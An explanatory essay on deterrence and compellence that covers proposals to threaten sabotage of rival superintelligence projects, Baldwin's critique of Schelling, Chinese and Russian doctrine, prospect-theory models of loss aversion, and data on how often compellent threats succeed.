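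The trigger is defined much less exactly than the sequence. States would act against "destabilizing" projects, and a government should expect sabotage if *any* rival believes the government's project poses an unacceptable risk. An especially alarming sign would be an effort to have AI systems improve their successors with little human involvement, which Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion. They say that defining the thresholds for escalation is one of the problems with no tidy technical solution.

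States would first rely on spies and hackers to see whether a rival had crossed a threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues say a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to let them into most AI companies. States could also threaten sabotage to demand inspections, which would help them avoid attacking data centres that only run ordinary consumer services. In future, an AI system might inspect a site and report only whether the site complied with the rules, without revealing the owner's secrets.

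### Is the sabotage threat deterrent or compellent?

Under a static baseline, MAIM is deterrence, because it is meant to keep any state from gaining a dominance that none has yet. But Hendrycks and colleagues write that several well-funded projects to build superintelligence are already under way. Under a moving baseline, the threat is compellent, because a company or government that expects to succeed would have to give up the success it expects. Like other demands to stop, it is also hard to apply, because somebody must decide when the project has gone too far.

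Nuclear deterrence has a clearer trigger than a threat to sabotage an AI project. A state can threaten to retaliate after a distinct event, such as a missile launch. Sabotage has to come before the project succeeds, while the evidence is still incomplete. AI systems also improve gradually, so each advance may seem too small to justify an attack. As with salami tactics, each step that goes unanswered becomes part of the status quo.

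The proposal also contains demands that are compellent under either baseline. A state that has never let foreign inspectors into its data centres would be making a new concession if it admitted them under threat. Some of the sabotage is brute force, because ruining a training run stops the work for a while whether or not the owner agrees. Hendrycks and colleagues count it as an advantage of covert attacks that the owner may take the failure for an ordinary technical fault, but an owner who does so won't learn from the attack what to do differently. They also want each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge, and an unnoticed attack does little to demonstrate it.

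Iran responded to the bombing of its plants by shutting out inspectors, and a state whose data centres came under attack might do the same. It might also speed up its work, since, as Schelling warned, an enemy who expects an attack whatever he does has more reason to do the forbidden thing quickly.

### Objections to the proposal

Some critics doubt that the danger is as great as MAIM assumes. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites several analysts who question whether AI could give one state a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the lasting ability to get its way across every form of power. To achieve that, the state would have to reduce the harm its rivals could do in retaliation, including with nuclear weapons, to a tolerable level. One of them, Coates, concludes that the technical conditions make this unlikely.

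*Superintelligence Strategy* gives a partial answer. The threat depends on what rivals believe, so a government that wrongly expects to face a dominant opponent may still attack. Patell and Guest accept this point but note that analysts disagree widely about how likely such an attack is, with Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and Burdette and colleagues at the low end. If the low estimates are right, a threat of sabotage may be too weak to restrain anyone.

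The target of sabotage can also make threats of its own. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked steps for protecting AI systems by importance. Their top priority was a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets. If the United States adopted one, a rival considering an attack on an American data centre would have to weigh the expected retaliation. MAIM needs each state to remain vulnerable, whereas this strategy is meant to make attacks not worth attempting.

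Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate attempts to escape that vulnerability. They compare such attempts to Cold War missile defences and suggest formal understandings against fortifying data centres, similar to the 1972 treaty that limited those defences. However, they also want companies to protect their AI models from terrorists and other rogue actors. Better security against thieves would probably make it harder for rival states to see what a project was doing, and so to tell when the trigger had been reached.

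Another objection is that the proposal dismisses reassurance too quickly. In a later paper, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) wrote that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". Patell and Guest reply that this overlooks that states could build trust deliberately.

### How a leading state could show restraint

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could persuade its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it became able to. They call this strategy restraint. It would not require the United States to stop developing AI, so a rival would need to demand only that the United States not use AI to destroy the rival. Under a static baseline, that demand is deterrent, and a government with no such plan gives up little by complying.

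A government can make the promise believable by ensuring that breaking it would harm the government itself, which scholars call tying hands. For example, a president could publicly promise to respect other states' sovereignty, so that breaking the promise would damage the country's reputation. The promise holds if the harm from breaking it, *K*, is greater than the gain, *G*. Suppose *K* is 20 and *G* is 10. The promise is believable today, but if AI raises the gain to 200, an aggressive government could wait until it had the advantage and then break its word. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They add that American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and that other states might be too weak to punish the United States.

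Intentions can also change (the "type shift problem"). A sincere government may lose an election, or its members may grow more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. If each of the next three elections had a 10 per cent chance of producing an aggressive government, the chance of getting at least one would be about 27 per cent.

Restraint becomes easier if adversaries are uncertain. A rival will fear for its survival only if it thinks that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, and that the United States would then use it against the rival. If the rival puts these chances at 50, 50 and 60 per cent, each assuming the ones before, its overall estimate of the danger is 15 per cent. If it would risk a preventive war only above 10 per cent, reducing the last figure to 30 per cent would be enough, because the overall estimate would fall to 7.5 per cent. The rival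 may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the reassurance has to last only until then.

Patell and Guest respond to the complaint that reassurance does adversaries an undeserved favour by arguing that the United States has its own interest in avoiding a preventive war. During the Cold War, it sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability when it could have prioritised winning a nuclear war. Patell and Guest also argue that a government promise matters even when private companies do most of the AI work, because rivals may not distinguish the companies from the state. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private AI laboratory, as an extension of American state power.

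Patell and Guest admit that a promise of restraint would probably not reassure a rival that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and would want to use it. Such a rival could not enforce the promise later, so it would have reason to demand a halt now. Patell and Guest therefore also consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, steps that would make it very difficult or impossible for the United States to carry out such an attack. Some of the measures that might be most reassuring depend on technology that does not yet exist.

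## Whether the distinction is only a matter of wording

A rival that wants an AI project halted can say "stop building" or "do not build any further", and the project's owner would have to do the same thing to comply with either demand. Baldwin thought threats in general could be reworded like this. In his 1979 article on power, he wrote that he knew of no earlier challenge to Schelling's distinction between deterrence and compellence. He argued that scholars should be wary of the distinction until someone defined it more precisely.

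### Baldwin's argument

Any deterrent threat can be restated as a compellent one, and vice versa. Deterring the Soviet Union from launching a nuclear attack means compelling it to do something other than launch one. Compelling South Africa to end white rule means deterring it from continuing white rule. Because both tasks can be described either way, the wording cannot explain why the second was harder than the first.

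Baldwin explained why deterrence seems easier than compellence by pointing to the outcome's autonomous probability, its chance of occurring without a threat. People usually speak of deterrence when they want to prevent something that was already unlikely, such as a nuclear attack, a murder or a hijacking, and of compellence when they want to bring about something unlikely. In Baldwin's view, Schelling's remark that "it is easier to deter than to compel" was therefore closer to a truism than a discovery.

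Baldwin explained most of Schelling's other differences in the same way. Schelling said, for example, that a challenger often has to start carrying out a compellent threat to make it credible. Baldwin replied that such threats need a lot of credibility because they are so unlikely to succeed in the first place. He also argued that compliance looks like surrender because the target is doing something nobody expected it to do.

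He illustrated this with two threats from a gunman. "Breathe or I'll shoot" is compellent in form, but it is easy to obey, and an onlooker couldn't tell that the victim was obeying. "Don't breathe or I'll shoot" is deterrent in form, but obeying it is conspicuous and soon becomes impossible. Obeying a compellent threat is conspicuous if the gunman orders his victim to stand on his head and whistle "Yankee Doodle".

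Baldwin also denied that deterrent demands are clearer than compellent ones. "Stop where you are" is not a simple instruction when a hijacker gives it to a pilot at 30,000 feet. A tired father who says "leave me alone" will have to explain whether the child may stay in the room and listen to records, whereas "go play in the yard" needs no explanation. For either kind of threat, he thought the credibility of assurances depended on whether the threatener had reasons to break them.

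### Why success rates can mislead

Suppose a state faces a 4 per cent chance of attack each year, and its deterrent threat cuts this to 1 per cent. Another state demands, under threat, that its neighbour hand over a port. The threat raises the chance that the neighbour hands it over from 5 to 45 per cent.

| | Deterrent threat | Compellent threat |
|---|---|---|
| Desired outcome | No attack this year | The neighbour hands over the port |
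| Chance without the threat | 96% | 5% |
| Chance with the threat | 99% | 45% |
| Change in the odds | 3 points | 40 points |
| Share of successes that would have happened anyway | About 97% | About 11% |

The last row assumes that neither threat ever backfires. The compellent threat made a difference in forty attempts out of a hundred, and the deterrent threat in only about three years out of a hundred. Someone who counted only outcomes would wrongly conclude that the deterrent threat worked more than twice as often.

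This does not show that compelling is easier, because the deterrent threat could have improved the odds by at most 4 points, and it removed three quarters of the danger. The result also depends on the length of the period. If the yearly chances stay the same, the chance of at least one attack in 25 years is about 64 per cent without the threat and 22 per cent with it, a difference of 42 points. The example shows that a success rate is little evidence of a threat's effect unless one also knows what would have happened without the threat.

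Baldwin admitted in a footnote that autonomous probability is not the same as the chance that a threat will succeed. A target that dislikes the threatener may refuse to do something *because* the threatener wants it. For the article, he assumed that unlikely outcomes are hard to bring about and likely ones are easy, and he called this assumption arbitrary.

The assumption leaves out an important problem for compellence, which is that a demand can make the target less willing to comply, as with Dulles's refusal to evacuate Quemoy under duress. To use hypothetical figures, Beijing's demand could have lowered the chance of evacuation from 30 per cent to 10 per cent. A deterrent threat can also provoke defiance, but a target that complies by staying where it is can more easily deny that it gave in. Compellence may therefore be difficult partly because of how the target reacts to the demand, as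 well as because compliance was unlikely to begin with.

### What survives restatement

Baldwin's example of the gunman shows that grammar is a poor way to sort threats. The victim is already breathing, so "don't breathe" requires him to stop something he is doing. If one sorts threats by their effect on the status quo, this threat is compellent. Schelling's observations fit it well, because compliance is visible and the victim needs to know how long he must hold his breath. "Breathe or I'll shoot" is deterrent by the same test, because the victim only has to carry on as before, as with a demand that Castro keep the water running to Guantánamo.

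Baldwin could reply that people usually carry on with what they are doing, so sorting threats by present behaviour is mostly a way of sorting them by autonomous probability, the likelihood that the target would comply without the threat. Cases where the two criteria give different results are more informative. Zhou Enlai's 1950 warning about the 38th parallel was deterrent by present behaviour, because US forces had not yet crossed. But Washington had already approved the crossing, so the autonomous probability of compliance was very low, and the warning failed. Baldwin would expect this result, although a single case cannot settle the matter.

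Some of the difference between deterrence and compellence remains even when both targets are equally likely to comply without a threat. Suppose one government wants a garrison to leave an island by Friday, and another wants a garrison not to cross a line. Without a threat, each garrison has an even chance of complying. The first government can reword its demand as a prohibition, "do not be on the island after Friday", but if both sides then do nothing, the garrison will still be there on Saturday and the government will have to attack or back down. The second government can reword its prohibition as an instruction, "stay on your side", and if both sides do nothing, it has what it wanted.

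Rewording a threat therefore does not change who must act first, whether waiting is safe, or whether a deadline is needed. Both versions of the demand to leave the island have to include "Friday", whereas the threat to defend the line needs no date.

"Doing nothing" here has to mean letting the present course continue, as when a pilot keeps flying or a government keeps building weapons under an existing programme.

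Schelling's claim that deterrent threats are clearer is harder to defend. The compellent demand "Leave the port by noon" is clearer than the deterrent demand "do nothing that threatens our security". His claim that compliance with a compellent threat is visible holds in part. Anyone can see a garrison sail away, but if it was due to leave that week, nobody can tell whether the threat made it go. Baldwin was right that Schelling's comparison needed to account for how likely the target was to comply without a threat, but the difference between the two kinds of threat is not only verbal. People may also dislike losing what they have more than missing a gain, which would make compellence harder.

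### Chinese and Russian usage

Governments also choose between these words when they describe each other. Baldwin quotes the historian Richard Pipes, who wrote in 1977 that Americans viewed nuclear weapons as a deterrent while the Russians saw them as a "compellant". Chinese and Russian military writers often use a single term for both deterrence and compellence.

Translators usually render the Chinese term *weishe* as "deterrence". According to *Science of Military Strategy* (2020), a People's Liberation Army National Defense University textbook for senior officers, the two basic functions of strategic *weishe* are to stop an opponent from doing something and to coerce it into doing something. The textbook thus contains Schelling's distinction but puts both halves under one term, much as he put both under "coercion". The translation causes confusion because it leads English readers to think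 that "deterrence" includes forcing an opponent to act.

The textbook's methods of *weishe* range from parades and exercises to jamming an opponent's communications, closing off areas of sea and air, and "cautionary" strikes, which are small attacks meant to show that China can and will use force. These strikes are supposed to respond to a serious provocation, and commanders are told to prevent them from growing into a war.

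The textbook also separates just from unjust *weishe*. It presents American practice as a tool of hegemony, and Chinese practice as self-defence that China adopts only after an attack. But it allows China to use military means whenever another actor challenges national unity or threatens the country's development interests, including when no one has attacked it. Beijing could therefore claim self-defence while using military pressure to make Taiwan accept unification, even though success would change who governs the island.

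Rice (2025), in *Understanding Weishe*, shows why the translation of *weishe* matters. In October 2022 the Chinese Communist Party's congress called on the PLA to build "a strong strategic *weishe* force system". This sounds like a plan to prevent attacks if *weishe* means deterrence, but like a plan to make other states give way if it means coercion. Rice leaves the word untranslated because the right English term depends on the context. Under Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping, he writes, *weishe* was mainly meant to keep wars on China's borders from spreading into China. Its uses now include shaping the situation in peacetime, making an adversary abandon its aims in a crisis, and changing the course of a war.

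Russian military writers use *sderzhivanie*, which means restraining or holding back. The French research institute Ifri (2025) traces how they widened the term's scope. Between 1993 and 2003 they extended nuclear deterrence to conventional wars and accepted that Russia might use nuclear weapons first, either to prevent such a war or to keep an enemy from continuing it. From the 2000s they made nuclear deterrence part of a broader "strategic deterrence". According to the British institute Chatham House, this combines containment, deterrence and coercion, applies in peace and war, and includes political, legal and economic measures. Kofman, Fink and Edmonds (2020), in *Russian Strategy for Escalation Management*, list deterrence through limited use of force among its key concepts.

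Russia's current nuclear policy allows for both deterrent and compellent threats. *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence*, which Putin approved in November 2024, calls the policy "defensive in nature" in the Foreign Ministry's official English text. But if a war breaks out, the policy also aims to end it on terms acceptable to Russia and its allies, which could require an enemy to give up territory or abandon an ally.

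The document also lists risks that nuclear deterrence is meant to "neutralize", including missile defences an adversary already has, the expansion of alliances towards Russia's borders, and large military exercises nearby. Neutralising a missile defence could mean discouraging its owner from attacking, which is deterrence, or making the owner remove it, which is compellence. The document does not specify which. It also promises to protect Russia's territorial integrity, which in Moscow's view includes Crimea.

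According to Chatham House, Soviet leaders described American policy in the language of intimidation. Some Russian strategists now want to describe Russia's own policy that way. *From Restraining to Deterring* (2024) proposes replacing nuclear *sderzhivanie* with *ustrashenie*, which means instilling fear. The paper insists that this is more than a play on words, because the change is meant to strengthen the policy as well as rename it.

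### "Restoring deterrence"

American officials often avoid the word "compellence" and speak of deterrence instead. In January 2020, after an American strike killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo gave a speech called "The Restoration of Deterrence: The Iranian Example". H. R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, wrote that both the strike and economic sanctions were meant to restore deterrence. In February 2021 the commander of American forces in the Middle East, General Kenneth McKenzie, described a state of "contested deterrence" with Iran.

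Borghard (2021) objects in *Reality Check #3* that deterrence has failed if it needs to be restored. She argues that a government that then tries to change its adversary's behaviour is practising coercion, by which she means compellence.

This is only partly right. A government that punishes one attack to discourage the next can still be practising deterrence, because it asks the attacker only not to attack again. The Soleimani strike can be understood that way. Sanctions meant to make Iran abandon existing policies cannot be understood as deterrence, so McMaster's phrase covered two different kinds of pressure.

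Israeli officials used the same language about Gaza in November 2012 and the summer of 2014. Goldman (2015), in *Navigating Deterrence*, writes that they aimed to halt rocket fire by making the consequences worse for Hamas and other armed groups. Israel was trying to deter the next rocket if each one is a separate act, but to compel Hamas to end a campaign if the rockets were all part of one. Goldman cites a 2012 Bloomberg headline in which Defence Minister Ehud Barak promised to hit Hamas "until" deterrence was restored. Schelling associated that word with compellence, which fits here because the rockets would have continued unless Hamas changed what it was doing. After a ceasefire, a threat to resume the bombing would be deterrent.

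Loose use of the word can also hide a disagreement about what force is for. When the United States considered attacking Syria in 2013 over its use of chemical weapons, General Martin Dempsey testified that his task was to find options to "deter", which he said meant both changing the regime's calculations and reducing its ability to use the weapons. The first is coercion and the second is brute force. Goldman points out that the two call for different targets. Planners could try to influence President Bashar al-Assad's decisions by threatening anything he valued, including the Hezbollah fighters supporting him, but to reduce his ability to use chemical weapons they would concentrate on targets connected with those weapons.

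Goldman's other example is Libya in 2011. President Obama warned Muammar Qaddafi of military action to prevent a massacre in Benghazi, but had already declared that Qaddafi must leave power. Qaddafi therefore had little reason to think that sparing the city would save him.

The American government still describes its policy towards China as deterrence. Its 2026 National Defense Strategy is titled "Restoring Peace Through Strength for a New Golden Age of America" (McBrien, *Trump Administration Releases 2026 National Defense Strategy*, 2026). According to Bloomberg Government's *US Defense Strategy Downplays Threat of Confrontation With China* (2026), the strategy calls for deterrence "through strength, not confrontation" and says the US does not want to dominate or humiliate China. It also tells the Defense Department to maintain a favourable military balance in the region. This preserves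 the status quo if the baseline is what each side has now. But if the Chinese government expected the balance to shift its way, it would lose an expected gain.

American officials have been more open about compelling Iran. In June 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, said new strikes were "not to restart the war but to set the terms for a deal", as Benari (2026) reports in *Hegseth*. In December he described military operations as a guarantee that Iran would never acquire nuclear weapons, according to Israel National News' *Hegseth* (2026). Such a guarantee is closer to brute force because it does not depend on Iran's agreement.

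### What governments gain from the word

Borghard suspects that officials prefer "deterrence" because it sounds more legitimate than coercion. The word also implies that the other side is trying to change the status quo, which lets the speaker choose the baseline without defending the choice. China can thus present pressure for unification as protecting an existing national unity. Russia can say it is defending its own territory when it threatens anyone who tries to retake Crimea. American officials can describe an attempt to change Iran's policies as restoring an earlier, calmer situation.

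Promising to restore deterrence, rather than demanding a public concession from Hamas, may also make it easier for Israel to stop fighting. An Israeli government that demands a concession will look unsuccessful if it stops without one, but it can declare deterrence restored because nobody can directly observe whether Hamas is deterred. Later rocket fire may show that the declaration was premature. Hamas can also stop firing without admitting that it gave in.

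A vague label can make a threat less effective. As Borghard argues, a target needs to understand what the threatening state wants, and it cannot tell from talk of "contested" or "restored" deterrence which behaviour would end the pressure.

The Marshall Center's *Strategic Sderzhivanie* warns that describing compellence with a defensive-sounding word could also mislead the Kremlin about its own conduct. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Evolving Russian Concept of Strategic Deterrence*, Russian writers tend to regard their country's conflicts as defensive, preventive and just. Chatham House adds that this way of thinking ignores how Russian "deterrence" may look to the states it is aimed at. If those states respond by strengthening their forces, Moscow may take this as further evidence that it was under threat all along.

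## Giving up what one holds versus forgoing a gain

A garrison told to leave an island loses something it has, whereas one told not to land there only misses a gain. If people mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, compelling should take a bigger threat than deterring, even when the island is worth the same to both garrisons. This idea comes from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed from experiments with small bets. Whether this aversion to loss makes compellence harder depends on how the target adds up gains and losses, and on what it thinks it already owns.

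### The reference point

Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, assumes that people judge an option by how well off each possible outcome would leave them, weighted by its probability. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) found this unrealistic for small stakes. Someone offered a $20 bet on a coin toss usually thinks about winning or losing $20 rather than about their total wealth after the bet.

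Prospect theory therefore measures outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point, which is often the status quo. It holds that people weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size, which is called loss aversion. It also holds that people have diminishing sensitivity, so going from a $10 loss to a $20 loss feels like a bigger change than going from a $110 loss to a $120 loss.

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, measured both effects in 25 graduate students, who chose between gambles and sure sums over three one-hour sessions. The typical student would accept an even chance of losing $50 only with an even chance of winning about $101. When a possible loss rose from $20 to $50 in another problem, the students wanted the possible win to rise by $62. When every outcome was $70 higher, so that nobody could lose money, they wanted only $29 more for the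 same $30 change.

Tversky and Kahneman summarised such choices with a function. A gain of *x* has the value *x*^0.88, and a loss of *x* has the value −2.25 × *x*^0.88. Because the exponent is below 1, sensitivity diminishes as gains and losses grow, and the factor of 2.25 gives losses extra weight. Both numbers are medians across the students.

### Deterring a seizure and compelling a surrender

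Schaub (2004), in *Deterrence, Compellence, and Prospect Theory*, applied prospect theory to threats. Schaub argued that, under expected utility theory, compellence is harder than deterrence only if some outside factor affects the two kinds of threat differently.

Suppose an object is worth 100 to the target and the threatened punishment, *c*, is certain to follow defiance. A target that seizes the object gains 100 and suffers *c*, so deterring it requires *c* to be above 100. A target that already has the object can surrender it and lose 100, or keep it and suffer *c*, so compelling it to surrender the object also requires *c* to be above 100.

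With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, the gain of 100 has a value of about 57.5. A punishment of 40 has a value of about −57.8, which is just enough to deter the seizure. But surrendering the object is a loss with a value of about −129.5, so only a punishment above 100 is enough to compel the target to give it up. Compelling the target therefore takes two and a half times as much punishment as deterring it.

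This result depends on the target valuing the gain and the punishment separately. If the target weighs only the net result, a punishment of 60 does not deter it from seizing an object worth 100, because it still comes out 40 ahead. Deterring it then takes a punishment of 100, the same as compelling it to give the object up.

Tversky and Kahneman's gambles do not show which method people use, because a player either won or lost, never both. This is only a guess, but a government may be more likely to count the prize and the punishment separately when they differ in kind, such as an island and dead soldiers, than when both are export earnings.

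Most punishments are uncertain, however, and uncertainty restores some of the difference. The table shows how large the punishment must be when it is certain and when it has a 50 percent chance of happening.

| How the target judges outcomes | Certain punishment: to deter | Certain punishment: to compel | Even chance: to deter | Even chance: to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
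| Prospect theory, gain and punishment valued separately | 40 | 100 | 87 | 220 |
| Prospect theory, net result only | 100 | 100 | 140 | 220 |

In the bottom row, a state that seizes the object and risks a punishment of 140 has even chances of ending up 100 ahead or 40 behind. Loss aversion makes the possible loss matter about as much as the possible gain. A state told to surrender the object must choose between a sure loss and a gamble on losing either nothing or more. Diminishing sensitivity makes the gamble more attractive, so compelling the state takes a punishment of 220 rather than 200. These figures take the probabilities at face value. Prospect theory also holds that people misjudge probabilities, and including Tversky and Kahneman's estimates of that would widen the gap between the punishments needed to deter and to compel.

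Schaub used experimental findings to estimate the effort each kind of threat requires, and concluded that deterrence takes less effort than expected utility theory predicts and compellence takes more. The even-chance figures fit this conclusion. Schaub also found that as the stakes and the threatened costs grow, the relative effort falls substantially for deterrence but only slightly for compellence. Tversky and Kahneman's function cannot produce that pattern, because it makes the required punishment a fixed share of the prize. Deterring the seizure of an object worth 1,000, for example, would take a punishment of about 400, the same share as for a less valuable object.

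### When both sides think the object is theirs

A state that wants an island may regard it as lost property rather than a possible gain. Its reference point then includes the island, and leaving it with a neighbour means accepting a loss of 100. Deterring this state from seizing the island takes a punishment of 100, imposed with certainty, rather than 40, so deterrence no longer has an advantage over compellence. Britain had held the Falkland Islands since 1833, but Argentines still regarded the islands as stolen when their military government seized them in 1982.

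Compromise also becomes harder. Suppose two states can split the island evenly or fight over it, with an even chance of winning all of it. If each regards itself as starting with nothing, half the island is a gain worth about 31 and the gamble is worth about 29, so both prefer to split it. If each regards the whole island as already its own, half of it is a loss of about 70 and the gamble is a loss of about 65, so both prefer to fight. This preference for fighting is weak, and it disappears if the fighting itself would cause each side losses of more than about 4 on the scale that puts the island at 100.

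Knopf, Harrington and Pomper (2016), in *Real-World Nuclear Decision Making*, suggest asking whether a state that looks aggressive thinks it is avoiding a future loss or reversing a past one. A Responsible Statecraft commentary describes the war in Ukraine in these terms. Ukraine's reference point is its border before Russia annexed Crimea, so a settlement recognising a new border would be a loss. Russia occupies nearly a fifth of Ukraine, which looks like a gain, but the Russian government is judging by Ukraine's alignment with the West rather than by territory, and regards that alignment as a loss.

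Changes in power can produce the same clash. *Territorial Gains and Losses*, a thesis on territorial disputes, argues that a rising power sets its reference point at what it thinks it now deserves, while a declining power keeps the old status quo as its reference point. Any compromise between these points looks like a loss to both powers.

A new possession can become part of the reference point very quickly. In a well-known experiment, people who had just received a mug wanted more money to part with it than other people would pay to get one. Governments may take longer to adjust to gaining territory, but the Argentine case suggests that a former owner can take far longer to adjust to losing it. For many years after a seizure, both sides may therefore experience giving way as a loss. A baseline of present possession counts giving way as a loss only for the occupier, and a legal baseline counts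 it as a loss only for the recognised owner.

Prospect theory does not predict which reference point a government will use. Kahneman and Tversky described the reference point as the state to which a person has adapted, but they accepted that it can also depend on events the person has only imagined. As with the burden of complying, an analyst has to infer the reference point from evidence other than the refusal itself, such as what the government's leaders said and planned before the threat.

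### Experiments on threats and territory

Experimenters can avoid this problem by setting the reference point themselves, as Berejikian and Zwald did in a 2020 study in *Contemporary Security Policy*. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to consider crises in which one state was trying to protect another. Participants chose between military options whose possible outcomes the researchers had worded in different ways. Changing the wording alone changed how much risk participants would accept and how willing they were to escalate.

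That matters for deterrence because much of the theory assumes that the public's attitude to risk stays the same throughout a crisis. But the experiments examine how people choose between military options, and do not compare a demand to give something up with a demand not to take it.

*Replicating patterns of prospect theory for territorial decision under risk* reports two preregistered studies, with 149 participants in the United States and 253 in Britain, that replaced the money in Kahneman and Tversky's original problems with territory. The main theoretical comparisons came out as predicted 77 per cent of the time in the American study and 92 per cent in the British one. The exception was the reflection effect, the tendency to avoid risk when choosing between gains and to seek it when choosing between losses.

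The asymmetry in the worked example would remain without the reflection effect. If people valued each extra unit of gain or loss equally, but still gave losses 2.25 times the weight of gains, deterring a state that looked only at net results would take about 144 at even odds, while compelling it would take 200.

In *Loss Framing in Territorial Disputes*, Zhou, Goemans and Weintraub asked people in Argentina and Chile about disputed territory in Antarctica. Participants accepted more risk when the researchers presented the dispute as a loss to avoid rather than a gain to obtain. A hostile opponent also made them accept more risk and somewhat weakened the effect of the wording. Stories about past ownership of the territory did not have the effect the researchers expected.

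The finding on past ownership is surprising, since governments constantly appeal to it. In *Belief in territorial indivisibility and public preferences for dispute resolution*, Fang and Li (2022) found that historical ownership strengthened people's belief in Japan that a disputed territory could not be divided. The people who held that belief most strongly were much less likely to support negotiation and more likely to support confrontation, including military action. The two results are compatible, because a person can come to see land as indivisible without becoming more willing to take risks to get it.

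People can also use a fair share as their reference point. In an experiment reported in *A Preference for War* (Trager 2024), a national sample of American adults considered a dispute with Russia over resource-rich territory in the Arctic. They favoured an equitable split and became more willing to take risks when the United States would get less than that. These respondents could therefore see a demand as a loss even though their country had never held the territory.

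A much larger study supports diminishing sensitivity. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports surveys of 2,957 Americans in autumn 2024, before the actual war with Iran. Participants read a mock news article about such a war and chose between continuing a ground campaign and launching a nuclear strike on an Iranian city. Support for the strike was lower when it would cut expected American military deaths from 20,000 to 12,000 than when it would cut them from 8,000 to zero, although it would save 8,000 soldiers either way. Participants may simply have preferred to end American deaths altogether. If diminishing sensitivity explains the difference, the result suggests that a challenger gets less from each additional air strike once the target already expects heavy losses.

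None of these studies gave one group a deterrent demand and another group a compellent demand that was otherwise identical. Such an experiment would threaten all participants with the same punishment over the same object, but half would start with the object and half without it. The researchers would then compare how much punishment each group would accept to keep or get the object.

A study of mugs, described in Social Science Space, comes close to this design. In 2018, David Gal and Derek Rucker returned to the mug experiment. They told owners they would take the mug away and asked how much the owners would pay to keep it, instead of asking for a selling price. They asked people without a mug how much they would pay to get one. Paying to keep a mug is like a state accepting punishment rather than surrendering an island, and paying to get one is like accepting punishment to seize it. If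 losses weighed more than gains, the owners should have offered more, but the two groups offered similar amounts.

This counts against the version of the argument in which deterring takes only 40. The usual gap between buyers' and sellers' prices may come partly from a reluctance to trade at all, rather than from the pain of losing a mug. But paying a few dollars for a mug is a mild punishment, and people may treat ordinary spending differently from harm that someone else inflicts on them.

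### From individuals to governments

The figure of 2.25 comes from graduate students making hypothetical bets for a flat fee. People vary a great deal, and many weigh gains more heavily than losses. Leaders are also unusual, since most reached office by taking risks that other people avoid. Nobody should use 2.25 to calculate how much military force it takes to make a state withdraw a garrison.

Governments decide in groups, and groups might correct their members' errors. Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, tested this in three large experiments on several biases that can make people more warlike, including the tendency to take risks to avoid losses. Groups showed the biases about as strongly as individuals did. This removes one reason for dismissing the laboratory results, although an experimental group lacks the intelligence reports, rival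 ministries and career worries of a real cabinet.

Evidence from real governments is rarer. *Loss Aversion and Foreign Policy Resolve* examines 100 disputes that the United States started under Section 301, a law that lets it act against foreign trade practices it considers unfair. American officials fought harder and held out longer to prevent a loss than to secure a new gain.

These officials were making demands rather than receiving them, so the finding suggests another way loss aversion could favour deterrence. A state that deters is usually protecting a status quo it values, and may be more determined than a state that wants something new. A compellent threat could then be weakened by both the target's stubbornness and the challenger's lesser commitment. But the disputes were not an experiment. An industry that is losing sales already has workers and lobbyists to defend it, while an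 industry that might gain a new market often does not, and this could make officials fight harder even if they were not loss averse.

Scholars disagree about how much prospect theory should change deterrence theory. Berejikian (2002), in *A Cognitive Theory of Deterrence*, applied prospect theory to three standard deterrence games and found causes of failure that conflict with the conventional view. Sörenson (2024), in *Prospects of Deterrence*, applied it to a central deterrence game and found that the probabilities changed but the general dynamics did not. He concluded that prospect theory can supplement the standard assumptions but should not replace them.

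Knopf and colleagues found many useful insights in research on individual behaviour, but no single model that could predict what a state will do, and they warned about applying a science of individuals to a bureaucracy. They advised learning how the other side sees its own situation. For a government about to make a demand, that includes finding out whether the target already thinks of the object as its own.

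## How often compellent and deterrent threats succeed

Experiments have not settled whether people resist giving something up more than forgoing it, so the historical record matters. In researchers' counts of past outcomes, compellent threats appear to fail more often than deterrent threats. But the counts come from different studies with different rules, and they leave out every dispute in which one side gave way before anyone made a threat.

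### Compellent threats since 1918

Targets complied fully in 87 of the 210 episodes in Sechser's dataset, or 41.4 per cent. Sechser defines success strictly. A threat fails if the target meets only some of the demands, or if it refuses and then loses the disputed object by force, as Iraq lost Kuwait in 1991. The threat must also have caused the compliance. Sechser does not count Iran's release of its American hostages in 1981 as a success, because the American threat to use force had faded by then.

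| Type of threat | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger had higher military spending than the target | 59 of 163 | 36.2% |
| Challenger had lower military spending | 28 of 47 | 59.6% |
| Challenger had nuclear weapons and the target did not | 6 of 33 | 18.2% |
| Any other combination | 81 of 177 | 45.8% |
| Challenger made a show of force | 81 of 162 | 50.0% |
| No show of force | 6 of 48 | 12.5% |
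| Challenger was a democracy | 26 of 65 | 40.0% |
| Challenger was not a democracy | 61 of 145 | 42.1% |

Chance alone would rarely produce gaps as large as the first three. The first two are not independent evidence, however, because nuclear-armed states usually also have larger military budgets than the states they threaten. Sechser presents all four as simple comparisons whose results a fuller analysis might change.

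Compellent threats by strong states fail surprisingly often. Pauly told the podcast Trending Globally that compellent threats work about a third of the time and that American ones do no better. Weak targets may resist because they fear further demands from a strong challenger. Strong states may also get many concessions without making threats, which would leave only the harder cases in the data.

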